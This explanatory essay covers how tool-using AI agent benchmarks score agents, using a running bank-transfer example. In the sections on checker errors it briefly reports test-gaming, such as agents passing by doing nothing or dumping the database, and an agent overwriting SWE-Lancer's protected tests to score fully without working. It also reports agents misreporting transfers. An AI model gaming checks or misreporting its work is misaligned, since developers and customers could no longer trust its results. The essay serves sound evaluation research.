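The telecom tasks use only the check on particular conditions. For example, `assert_service_status("connected")` passes if the customer's phone service works.

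Barres and colleagues built the telecom tasks from small parts, each with code that creates a problem, code that solves it and code that checks the result. For example, one part turns on airplane mode, turns it off as the solution, and checks that the phone has service. They combined parts from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks and selected 114 for the benchmark. A program confirmed that the checks pass after the complete solution and that the task remains unsolved until then. This rules out some faulty tasks and reference solutions before any agent runs, including tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

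In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Newer models do far better on tau2-bench, where Gemini-3-Flash scored above 0.8 in Keren and colleagues' tests. Published scores may differ partly because researchers use different models to simulate the customer. *MAD-OPD*, for example, used Claude Opus 4.6.

BFCL has used state comparison for its multi-turn tasks since version 3. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3* describes two checks. At the end of each turn, the first compares the state of the simulated system, such as its files or user records, with the required state, so an agent that corrects a failed call within the turn still passes. The second covers requests that only read data, which leave no change to inspect. It requires the key calls to appear in the trajectory but allows extra ones, such as listing a folder several times.

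### Tests for unwanted changes

Comparing complete databases catches any side effect that remains in the data, but it can also reject harmless differences. Checking only a few conditions allows more variation but can miss damage elsewhere. For example, an agent could free up money for the transfer by cancelling a scheduled bill payment, and a test that checks only the two balances would pass it.

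*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes AppWorld, a benchmark published in 2024 by Trivedi and colleagues, as having 750 tasks in nine simulated apps with 457 APIs. The agent writes and runs programs to operate the apps, and unit tests then check the state for completion of the task and for unintended changes.

For the bank, such tests might require that:

- checking has gone down by $100 and savings has gone up by $100
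- the new entries in the transaction history are all transfers from checking to savings and add up to $100
- nothing else in the database has changed

The table compares these tests with the two simpler checks, assuming that the database includes the transaction history.

| Run | Identical database | Two balances only | Balances and unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transfer of $100 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
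| Two transfers of $50 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| One transfer of $100 and a cancelled bill payment | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| One transfer of $100, reported to the customer as failed | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the tests for unwanted changes accept the split transfer and reject the cancelled payment. Like STAGE-Claw, they allow several acceptable final states, but designers have to write more rules for each task.

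These tests check the data only before and after the run. If the agent sent $100 to a stranger by mistake and got it back before the end, the final balances would be right, and whether the tests detected the mistake would depend on what the transaction history recorded. An agent could also read private data without changing the balances.

### Milestones and forbidden events

To detect mistakes like these, a checker has to look at what happened during the run. ToolSandbox, a benchmark Apple researchers published in 2024, does this with "milestones", events that must happen, and "minefields", events that must not. The designers can require one milestone to come before another and leave the rest in any order. An agent gets partial credit for reaching some milestones, but a forbidden event reduces its score to zero.

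For the bank, the milestones could be the customer's confirmation followed by the transfer. An agent that transfers the money without asking would miss the first milestone, even though it leaves the right balances. The designers wouldn't make a balance check a milestone, because an agent can do the job without one. A transfer to any account other than savings could be a forbidden event, which would catch the payment to a stranger even if the agent later reversed it.

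Milestones also help with tasks the agent shouldn't complete. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that ToolSandbox includes deliberately unsolvable tasks, where the agent has to ask the user for something instead of acting. On such tasks, state comparison gives full marks to an agent that does nothing, as the empty responses on tau-bench showed. A milestone can require the agent to ask the question, and a forbidden event can rule out a call based on a guess.

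The designers still have to foresee which events matter. An agent that validly completes the task without reaching a milestone loses credit for that milestone. Qin and colleagues raised the same objection to fixed reference paths. The risk is smaller when there are few milestones and every acceptable solution must include them, as with the bank's confirmation rule.

### Success on every attempt

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that an agent completes on an average attempt. A bank also needs to know whether the agent will make the same transfer correctly every time. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. Coding benchmarks often use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. That makes sense when unit tests can pick out a working program, but not for bank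 transfers, which take effect before a customer can choose among them.

Suppose an agent tries a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. The estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. In other words, it is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With three successes in four attempts and *k* = 2, there are six possible pairs, and three of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.5. Squaring the success rate would give 0.75² = 0.56, which tends to be too high when there are few attempts.

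In this invented example, two agents each make four attempts at two tasks.

| Agent | Successes on task 1 | Successes on task 2 | Average success rate | pass^2 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The average doesn't distinguish between the agents. Agent A has the higher pass^2 because it reliably completes the first task, whereas B sometimes fails each task. B has the higher pass@2 because it never failed the same task twice.

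In Yao and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). The agent must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which a developer couldn't learn from the average.

Evaluation errors also accumulate in pass^k. If a judge model recognised 90% of true successes and its errors were independent, a perfect agent would get a pass^8 of only 43% (0.9⁸). A programmatic checker doesn't add random errors of this kind, but the simulated customer can. Barres and colleagues found critical errors by the simulated customer in 12% of retail conversations and 6% of telecom ones. If these errors occurred at random and each made the agent fail, a perfect agent's pass^8 would be about 36% in retail and 61% in telecom. Developers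 should therefore check the customer's side of the conversation before blaming the agent for a low pass^k.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard combines its scores

Gorilla, the project behind BFCL, announced version 4 in July 2025. Version 4 added tasks on web search, memory and sensitivity to format changes. The evaluation software has had updates since, including one in March 2026. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* lists 22 groups of tasks and gives the weights for the overall score.

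| Part | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | Web search and memory | 40% |
| Multi-turn | Longer conversations, some with missing functions or arguments | 30% |
| Live | Single-turn requests contributed by users | 10% |
| Non-live | Single-turn requests curated by experts | 10% |
| Hallucination | Not making a call when no function fits | 10% |

A sample run on EvalScope's page shows how the formula works. The model scored 35.8% on the agentic tasks, 37.5% on multi-turn, 85% on live, 85% on non-live and 95% on hallucination. Its overall score is 0.4 × 35.8 + 0.3 × 37.5 + 0.1 × (85 + 85 + 95), which is 52.1%. (The run used only ten tasks per group, so it says little about the model.)

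AST matching now determines only a fifth of the overall score. The formula first averages simple calls across the three programming languages, then averages that result with the other non-live groups, so simple Python calls, where most models do well, count for less than 1% of the overall score. The weights shift the emphasis to harder tasks, which should help separate strong models. Patil and colleagues found that leading models excelled at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory, changing conditions and long tasks. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* reports results for Qwen3-32B that fit this pattern, with 63.5% on basic multi-turn tasks and 33.5% on those with a long context.

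The new weights make the overall score less repeatable. The web-search tasks, which make up a fifth of the score, use a live search service, so their results can change from one week to the next even though the scoring code doesn't. A published overall score can also mislead if someone skipped part of the benchmark, because the summary scores count any category that wasn't run as zero, according to Gorilla's software documentation, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*.

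The weights are a judgement about what matters, and other developers may disagree with them. A bank whose agent never searches the web has little use for a score in which web search counts for 20 of the 100 points. The bank can use the separate results for multi-turn tasks, single-turn calls and abstention, which the software also reports.

### Scores for separate components

A single score can hide opposite changes in an agent's abilities. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained to write mathematical proofs, scored 10.8% on BFCL's simple Python calls and zero on the multi-turn tasks, but 95.8% on recognising that no function fits. It had evidently almost stopped calling functions. Under the version 4 weights, abstaining would add about 9.5 points to its overall score, and all its single-turn calls would add about one.

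*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* reports that further training on 100 examples raised the model's score on simple Python calls to 93.5%. But its abstention score fell from 95.8% to 21.7% because it often made calls when it shouldn't have. A developer who checked only the Python score would have missed this.

Gains and losses on different parts of a benchmark can also cancel out in the overall score. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), training on a cleaned dataset raised a small model's multi-turn score from 21.9% to 26.6%. Its non-live score fell by 3.3 points, and its two abstention scores fell from 88.8% to 75.0% and from 81.1% to 74.4%. Under the leaderboard's weights, these changes add up to almost exactly zero. The difference would still matter to a bank, because the new model is better at long conversations but more likely to make an unwanted transfer.

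A checker can go further and score the parts of each call. *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separately scores function choice, invented argument names, omitted argument names and argument values. It also scores each turn of the conversation separately, since users of mobile assistants often correct themselves, for example by changing the destination of a train journey. In tests of ten models, errors in argument names were a significant source of failure. A developer might fix these by renaming an argument or improving its description, which wouldn't help an agent that chooses the wrong function.

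Scoring arguments only where the agent chose the right function separates errors in arguments from errors in tool choice. Suppose one agent chooses correctly 80% of the time and then gets the arguments right in 90% of those cases, while another has the two figures reversed. Both make correct calls 72% of the time, but the first needs better tool choice and the second needs better arguments. MCPToolBenchPP, one of the benchmarks used in *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026), reports its scores this way.

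When Kutschka and Geiger described BFCL's tools to Mistral-Small-24B in TOON, a compact alternative to the usual JSON, the model's AST accuracy on non-live tasks fell from 89% to 53%. The model still wrote its calls in JSON. They suspect that smaller models have seen too little TOON in training, but the overall accuracy doesn't show whether the model chose wrong functions, misread argument names or wrote calls that the checker couldn't parse. The same change raised the model's accuracy on MCPToolBenchPP by 13 points, so a general inability to read TOON doesn't fully explain the drop.

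Scoring components separately is just as useful for complete tasks. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) splits success on tau2-bench's airline and retail tasks into whether the database is correct and whether the agent communicated the required information. An agent that makes the transfer but reports a failure would do well on the database score and badly on the communication score. Vaghasiya and colleagues argue for separate scores for tool calls, task completion and the verified outcome. Their own benchmark also records whether the agent succeeded on its first attempt or only after correcting a failed call.

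Developers can also locate a fault by changing the task. Barres and colleagues let the agent control the customer's tools as well as its own, so it didn't have to guide anyone. Agents scored about 20 points lower when they had to work through the customer, which suggests that many of their failures came from communication and coordination rather than working out the solution.

Component scores shouldn't replace an all-or-nothing score for the whole task. A call that transfers $1,000 instead of $100 has the right function, all three argument names and two of the three values. Averaging those component scores would give it 0.89, slightly higher than its ROUGE-L score.

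## Errors in programmatic checkers and tasks that still need a judge

The most serious objection to programmatic checkers is that they can be consistently wrong. If a benchmark mistakenly lists $310 as the required savings balance, every agent that correctly moves $100 fails, however often the developer repeats the evaluation. Because the scores agree perfectly, nothing prompts anyone to look for a mistake, whereas inconsistent verdicts from a judge model would at least give the developer a reason to be suspicious.

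### Four benchmarks checked by experts

Vaghasiya and colleagues, who ran the 23 LiveMCPBench evaluations, also measured how often benchmark verdicts are wrong. Three experts judged whether runs on 496 tasks from four benchmarks had succeeded, and they disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Scored mainly by | Tasks reviewed | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
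| tau2-bench | Programmatic checker | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| BFCL v4 | Programmatic checker | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge model | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge model | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The two checkers together were wrong on 16.3% of tasks and the two judges on 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. BFCL's checker had a higher error rate than MCP-Atlas's judge. The audit therefore doesn't support a general claim that code scores agents more accurately than a judge model does. The gap in error rates between tau2-bench and LiveMCPBench is too large to be due to chance, but those benchmarks differ in their tasks and agents as well as in their scoring.

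The experts' verdicts may contain errors too. The review took 89 hours, about 11 minutes per task, or under four minutes per expert if all three read every run. Vaghasiya and colleagues also built a competing benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so they had an interest in finding faults in the others.

An error rate alone doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. On tau2-bench, the checker wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three, so the agent's score was 4.5 points too low. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report wrong failures and wrong passes separately for the other three benchmarks.

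### State checks that are too strict

The agent failed 25 of 50 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, and in 20 of those failures the checker reported that the final state didn't match the required one. In some cases the agent had left out a required step, but in others the states differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request. The audit doesn't report how many of the 20 mismatches were harmless.

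The bank's database might store a memo with each transfer, for example. If the reference memo is "Savings" and the agent writes "savings.", a checker that compares complete records will fail a correct transfer. The designers could leave the memo out of the comparison, but then the checker would miss an agent that copied the customer's PIN into it. They could instead write a separate rule for what a memo may contain. Designers can usually correct an overly strict rule, but someone has to decide which differences are harmless.

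Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, found that checkers vary a lot in strictness. They re-examined 150 runs marked as failures on five benchmarks and concluded that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task, and in the other seven the task was broken.

| Benchmark | Where the agent works | Failures reviewed | Correct runs rejected | Broken tasks |
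|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Copies of websites | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | Websites where images matter | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| OSWorld | A desktop computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | The open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

WorkArena's checker looks up particular records and fields in the software's database, much as a checker for the bank would look up the balances. The reviewers found no errors in its 24 verdicts, but with so few runs, its true error rate could be as high as 14%. WebArena's checker often has to match the text of an answer, and it rejected a correct run in about a fifth of the cases. In one of these runs, the agent had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book.

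Two language models labelled all 150 runs, and people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. No person reviewed the other 46, so those labels could include mistakes that both models made.

### One required path

A checker that requires particular steps can also fail an agent for skipping an unnecessary one, such as a balance check before the transfer. The designers can fix this by removing that step from the reference.

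Checking the final state instead of the steps reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. OSWorld inspects the state of the computer at the end of the run, yet Dong and colleagues found that its checkers missed valid alternative solutions. The designers can add the end state of a missed solution to the permitted ones and rescore the stored runs, but only after someone notices the solution, so this fault is partly inherent in the method.

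Ending a run too early can cause a similar error. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe BFCL runs that ended before the agent could correct a mistake. The designers could let the conversation finish before scoring it, at least where an intermediate mistake does no harm. This wouldn't be suitable for bank transfers, since a payment to the wrong person may be impossible to reverse.

### Wrong references

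In one tau2-bench task, a customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. All five expected actions and the final database matched the reference, but the agent failed because its reply didn't contain "1628", a figure that included the flights the customer was cancelling. Vaghasiya and colleagues label this flight task as retail, so their labels for the tau2-bench tasks may not be entirely reliable.

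Replacing one number fixes that task permanently, for every agent. *Surfer 2* (2025), which introduces a web agent, describes similar corrections to 71 WebArena tasks. In one, the reference answer was 24 orders instead of 21, and in another, "cancelled" was misspelt as "canlled". The developers had a conflict of interest because they were correcting a test of their own agent, so they also reported a score without the corrections.

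WebArena-Verified builds the repairs into the benchmark. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), it has audited tasks and reference answers, deterministic evaluators and version-controlled data. Researchers can compare agents on the same corrected version instead of each making their own repairs.

References can also be too easy to satisfy. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass tau-bench's impossible airline requests by doing nothing, and that 6% of its retail tasks had the same weakness. A designer can find such tasks by running an agent that does nothing and checking which ones it passes, and can fix them by also requiring the agent to tell the customer why the request is impossible.

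The experts in the 2026 audit found a related case in which a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The agent passed because the reference was an unchanged database, but the experts called this a false pass. If the shop's policy didn't allow the returns, the unchanged database would be correct, and the transfer might be too. Without the policy and the full conversation, we can't tell whether the reference or the experts' verdict was wrong.

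### Searching for words in a reply

Many checkers test a reply by searching it for required text, as in the "1628" example. Even when the required text is correct, this search can misclassify what the agent told the user. If the bank's checker searches for "$100", it accepts "I did not move $100" and rejects "I moved one hundred dollars".

An agent can also pass by outputting far more than the task requires. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that output the entire database would pass 2% of tau-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks. They also found that WebArena's text search accepted the right answer even when it was surrounded by irrelevant material, and that its judge model accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". Together, these faults raised agents' scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

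Searching a log has the same weakness as searching a reply. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites, and one of its attacks makes a database pause by running a `SLEEP` command. The checker searched the database log for the word, so an agent could pass by putting `SLEEP` anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this flaw raised scores by 32.5 percentage points before the designers fixed it.

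When an answer is a number or a date, the designers can have the agent submit it as a separate argument, such as `total=708`, which code can compare exactly. They can't do this for the explanation that the customer reads. A person or a judge model has to decide whether two paragraphs mean the same thing, because a search for specific terms can't determine that, even with more terms added.

### Broken tools and websites

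Even when a checker is correct, the benchmark's tools may have defects. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared tools' documentation with what their code did and found seven defects among 34 tools that change data.

The documentation for a tau2-bench tool that adds mobile data requires an active phone line, but the code that checks this had been disabled. When researchers called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes and created an $80 bill. They then wrote 1,120 trajectories that used the defect, and the benchmark rewarded every one. None of the benchmark's own reference trajectories reaches the defect, so these results don't show that it has changed any published score.

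The clearest case is MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, the software replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but the record stays the same. The paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent isn't told about it. The grader checks the request the agent sent, so a successful action means only that the request was right. A careful agent that reads the record afterwards could conclude that its change had failed and send it again.

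The designers could make the tool change the record, or tell the agent that it won't. Comparing states would have exposed this problem immediately, because no agent could have reached the required state.

Agents can sometimes tamper with the checker. SWE-Lancer scores agents on programming jobs using tests stored in a password-protected file. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite those tests without the password and score 100% without doing any of the work. Keeping the tests on a system the agent can't reach prevents this.

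Tasks that depend on live websites can break again after each repair. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working because websites had changed their addresses, layouts or functions. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered one agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the agent would have lost that much only if it could have completed all 13 tasks when they worked, so the figure looks more like an upper limit. In AssistantBench, Dong and colleagues found that an agent got an error from one search engine and then a human-verification test from another.

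Freezing the website or running the tools locally prevents these faults but makes the test somewhat less realistic. *MCPAgentBench* (2025), a different benchmark from MCP-AgentBench, runs its tools locally to avoid such faults.

### Do rules undercount success?

Lù and colleagues found that the official rules for scoring web agents consistently underestimated success rates compared with expert judgments, whereas their GPT-4o judge usually overestimated them. The rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on WebArena and WorkArena++, although experts ranked GPT-4o higher on both. The judge made the same error on WebArena, so replacing the rules with that judge wouldn't have corrected the ranking there.

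A better judge can come closer than the official rules to the experts' overall success rates. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested its own judge, WebJudge, on the same runs. Running on GPT-4o, WebJudge gave success rates that differed from the experts' by 5.9 points on average, compared with 9.8 for the official rules. This is evidence against assuming that rules are always more accurate. But false passes and false failures can cancel out in a success rate, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that more individual verdicts were right.

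Reviewing failed runs by hand is another way to correct an undercount. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) changes a failure to a success only if the evidence shows that the agent met the requirements. Reviewers give the most weight to the environment state, and they don't accept a claim supported only by the agent's own memory. They publish the original and corrected scores together.

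That procedure can only raise a score, because nobody reviews the passes. Dong and colleagues' study has the same limitation. In Lù and colleagues' study, about 16% of the runs that the rules passed had actually failed, so a developer who reviews only the runs marked as failures could replace a score that is too low with one that is too high. Reviewing a random sample of both passes and failures would avoid this.

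### The judges' faults

The audit attributes several faults to judge-scored benchmarks. One is that LiveMCPBench's grading criteria change between runs, because its software generates new ones each time. *LiveMCPBench* uses a model to handle changing data and varied solutions, but neither requires new criteria for every run. The designers could write the criteria once and have people check them.

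Judges also mark unfinished tasks as complete, such as when one counted cereal in a shopping cart as purchased. Better instructions may make this error less common, but only checking the order database would confirm whether the order was placed.

The audit also criticises answer-only scoring. MCP-Atlas's judge is given only the final answer, so it can't detect a transfer that the agent reported but never made. The remedy for all these faults is mostly to give the judge fewer decisions, or to specify in advance what it decides and what evidence it gets.

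### The objection to scoring individual calls

In MCP-AgentBench, Guo and colleagues argue more broadly that benchmarks such as BFCL emphasise whether each call is correct and so fail to measure whether the agent completes the whole task. As evidence, they say that users of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, reportedly found Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than GPT-4o at complex tool use, while BFCL's rankings could differ. This evidence is weak because users' reports don't come from a controlled test.

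Results from other benchmarks support the objection better. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on tasks such as planning a week of hiking and camping with live weather and park information. GPT-4o's arguments matched the tools' schemas 98.3% of the time and GPT-5's 99.3%, but a judge model scored the two models only 0.39 and 0.68 out of 1 for fulfilling the task. Matching the schema is a low standard, but the example shows that a model can score highly on individual calls and still do poorly on the whole task.

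Many failures also occur outside the tool calls. In *MCP-Atlas*, a judge model diagnosed about 6,900 failed runs. It attributed 63.3% of them to problems such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or combining the results incorrectly, and the other 36.7% to the tool calls themselves. The shares depend on the judge's diagnoses, but a checker that examines only the calls would miss many of the other errors.

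Small error rates also add up over a long task. The reference solutions in *MCP-Atlas* average 9.8 steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would get all of them right only about 60% of the time, if its errors were independent. But an agent may correct a failed call and still complete the task.

The objection is therefore right about AST matching used alone. It is a less convincing argument for judge models, because state comparison also measures the whole task and BFCL now uses it for multi-turn conversations. Guo and colleagues' own judge would not work for a bank transfer either, because it compares only final answers.

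### Tasks that rules can't fully score

Some requests have no single correct result to compare with. In one MCP-Bench task, the user asks why patients with a certain kind of melanoma often become resistant to treatment, and wants the five most influential recent papers, clinical trials that are recruiting, and an explanation of the biology, with real paper IDs and trial numbers. Code can check that the papers exist and that the trials are open, but not whether the explanation is sound or whether the agent left out an important mechanism that the designers hadn't listed.

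**Tone.** A customer whose transfer is on hold for suspected fraud needs a clear explanation that doesn't sound like an accusation. A rule can forbid particular words, but an agent can be insulting without using any of them. A judge model is biased toward certain styles, so the bank would need to compare its verdicts with those of customers or staff.

A program can partly check clarifying questions. If a customer says "Move some money to savings", the agent should ask how much. A milestone can require a question before the transfer, but "Which account would you like to use?" would satisfy it without getting the amount. A better rule would require the simulated customer to have stated the amount before the transfer. That rule still wouldn't check whether the question was easy to understand or whether the agent had already asked unnecessary ones.

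Rules have the most trouble with valid solutions that nobody foresaw. Suppose the customer wants to move $100 only to avoid a fee for a low savings balance, and the agent finds that the bank will waive the fee. The customer may prefer the waiver, but a programmatic check that the savings balance is $300 would fail the run. A judge might correctly pass it, but might also pass a run in which the agent made up the waiver.

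It is safer to use the judge here to select failed runs for people to review. If it selects a run wrongly, a reviewer wastes a few minutes, but the run still counts as a failure. When reviewers find a valid solution, the designers can add it to the rules so that the same solution doesn't need a judge next time.

### Three mixed designs

Several benchmarks combine fixed criteria with a judge, but they differ widely in what they leave to the judge. The last column of the table shows the probable result for an agent that makes no transfer but reports the correct new balances.

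| Design | Decided by code | Left to the judge | Transfer reported but not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench | Whether the tool exists, the arguments fit its schema and the call runs | Task completion, argument accuracy, choice of tools and planning | Depends on the judge |
| MCP-Atlas | Only the arithmetic that combines the judge's scores | Whether the final answer contains each required fact | Passes |
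| Tool-Veritas | Whether the environment state meets all required conditions | Communication, policy adherence and adequacy of confirmations | Fails |

MCP-Bench leaves the most important decisions to the judge. Its rules can't distinguish $100 from $1,000, so the judge has to detect a wrong amount from a summary of the trajectory. The judge scores six qualities from 1 to 10, and Wang and colleagues average the results of five prompts that list the qualities in different orders. Three people rated their agreement with these scores from 0 (disagreement) to 2 (full agreement). Shuffling and averaging raised their average rating from 1.24 to 1.43, which still reflects noticeable reservations about the scores.

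*MCP-Atlas* gives its judge a narrower job. People write a list of facts that the answer should contain, 4.7 per task on average, and the judge checks each one separately. It awards 1 if the answer contains the fact, 0.5 if it contains part of it and 0 if not. If the task has *n* facts and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the score for fact *i*, then

coverage = (*s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*,

and the agent passes if coverage is at least 0.75.

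In one task, a user asks for the abstract of a paper and the date and location of the advertising campaign with the highest engagement. Three campaigns are tied. An agent that finds the paper but mentions only one campaign could get 1 for each of the two facts about the paper and at most 0.5 for each of the three about the campaigns. Its coverage would be at most 0.7, so it would fail. The score depends on what the agent found, not on how it searched or how well it writes.

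The threshold can also hide a serious error, since an agent that gets one of four facts completely wrong can still pass. The judge's instructions also allow numbers within 5% of the right value, so $285 could count as a correct report of a $300 balance. That tolerance may be reasonable for a population estimate, but a bank would have to require exact amounts and make some facts compulsory.

Three different judge models gave average pass rates of 62.3%, 63.9% and 65.4% on *MCP-Atlas*. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second with one judge and fifth with another, so asking narrow questions doesn't remove the effect of choosing a judge. These questions also take a long time to prepare, since each task took people an average of 4.6 hours to write, check and document.

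Tool-Veritas restricts the judge most. After each turn, code checks every required condition:

*C* = *g*<sub>1</sub> × *g*<sub>2</sub> × … × *g*<sub>m</sub>,

where each *g* is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A single failed condition makes *C* zero. Only if all the conditions hold does the judge assess qualities such as whether the agent's confirmation was adequate, and it can't turn a failed check into a pass. For the bank, an excellent explanation couldn't compensate for missing money.

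Vaghasiya and colleagues tested this design with six models on 70 tasks. Its verdict matched the experts' on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), and the other 19 were all successful runs that it marked as failures. It therefore had no false passes, but the experts considered only 55 runs failures, which is too few to rule out a true false-pass rate of around 5%. The tasks were the developers' own, so the 95.5% isn't directly comparable with the error rates they found in other benchmarks.

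The state checks passed 348 runs and the complete method passed 346, so the judge changed only two verdicts. At least 17 of the 19 errors must have come from the state checks. The test is good evidence for checking the state first, but it can't show how well the judge handles tone or policy.

The errors also affected some agents more than others. Tool-Veritas's verdicts matched the experts' on every run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it wrongly failed six runs by GPT-4o-mini. Sonnet's lead was 11 points under Tool-Veritas but only 3 under the experts' grading. Even a checker that never gives a false pass can exaggerate the gap between two agents if one more often completes tasks in ways the checker's rules don't allow.
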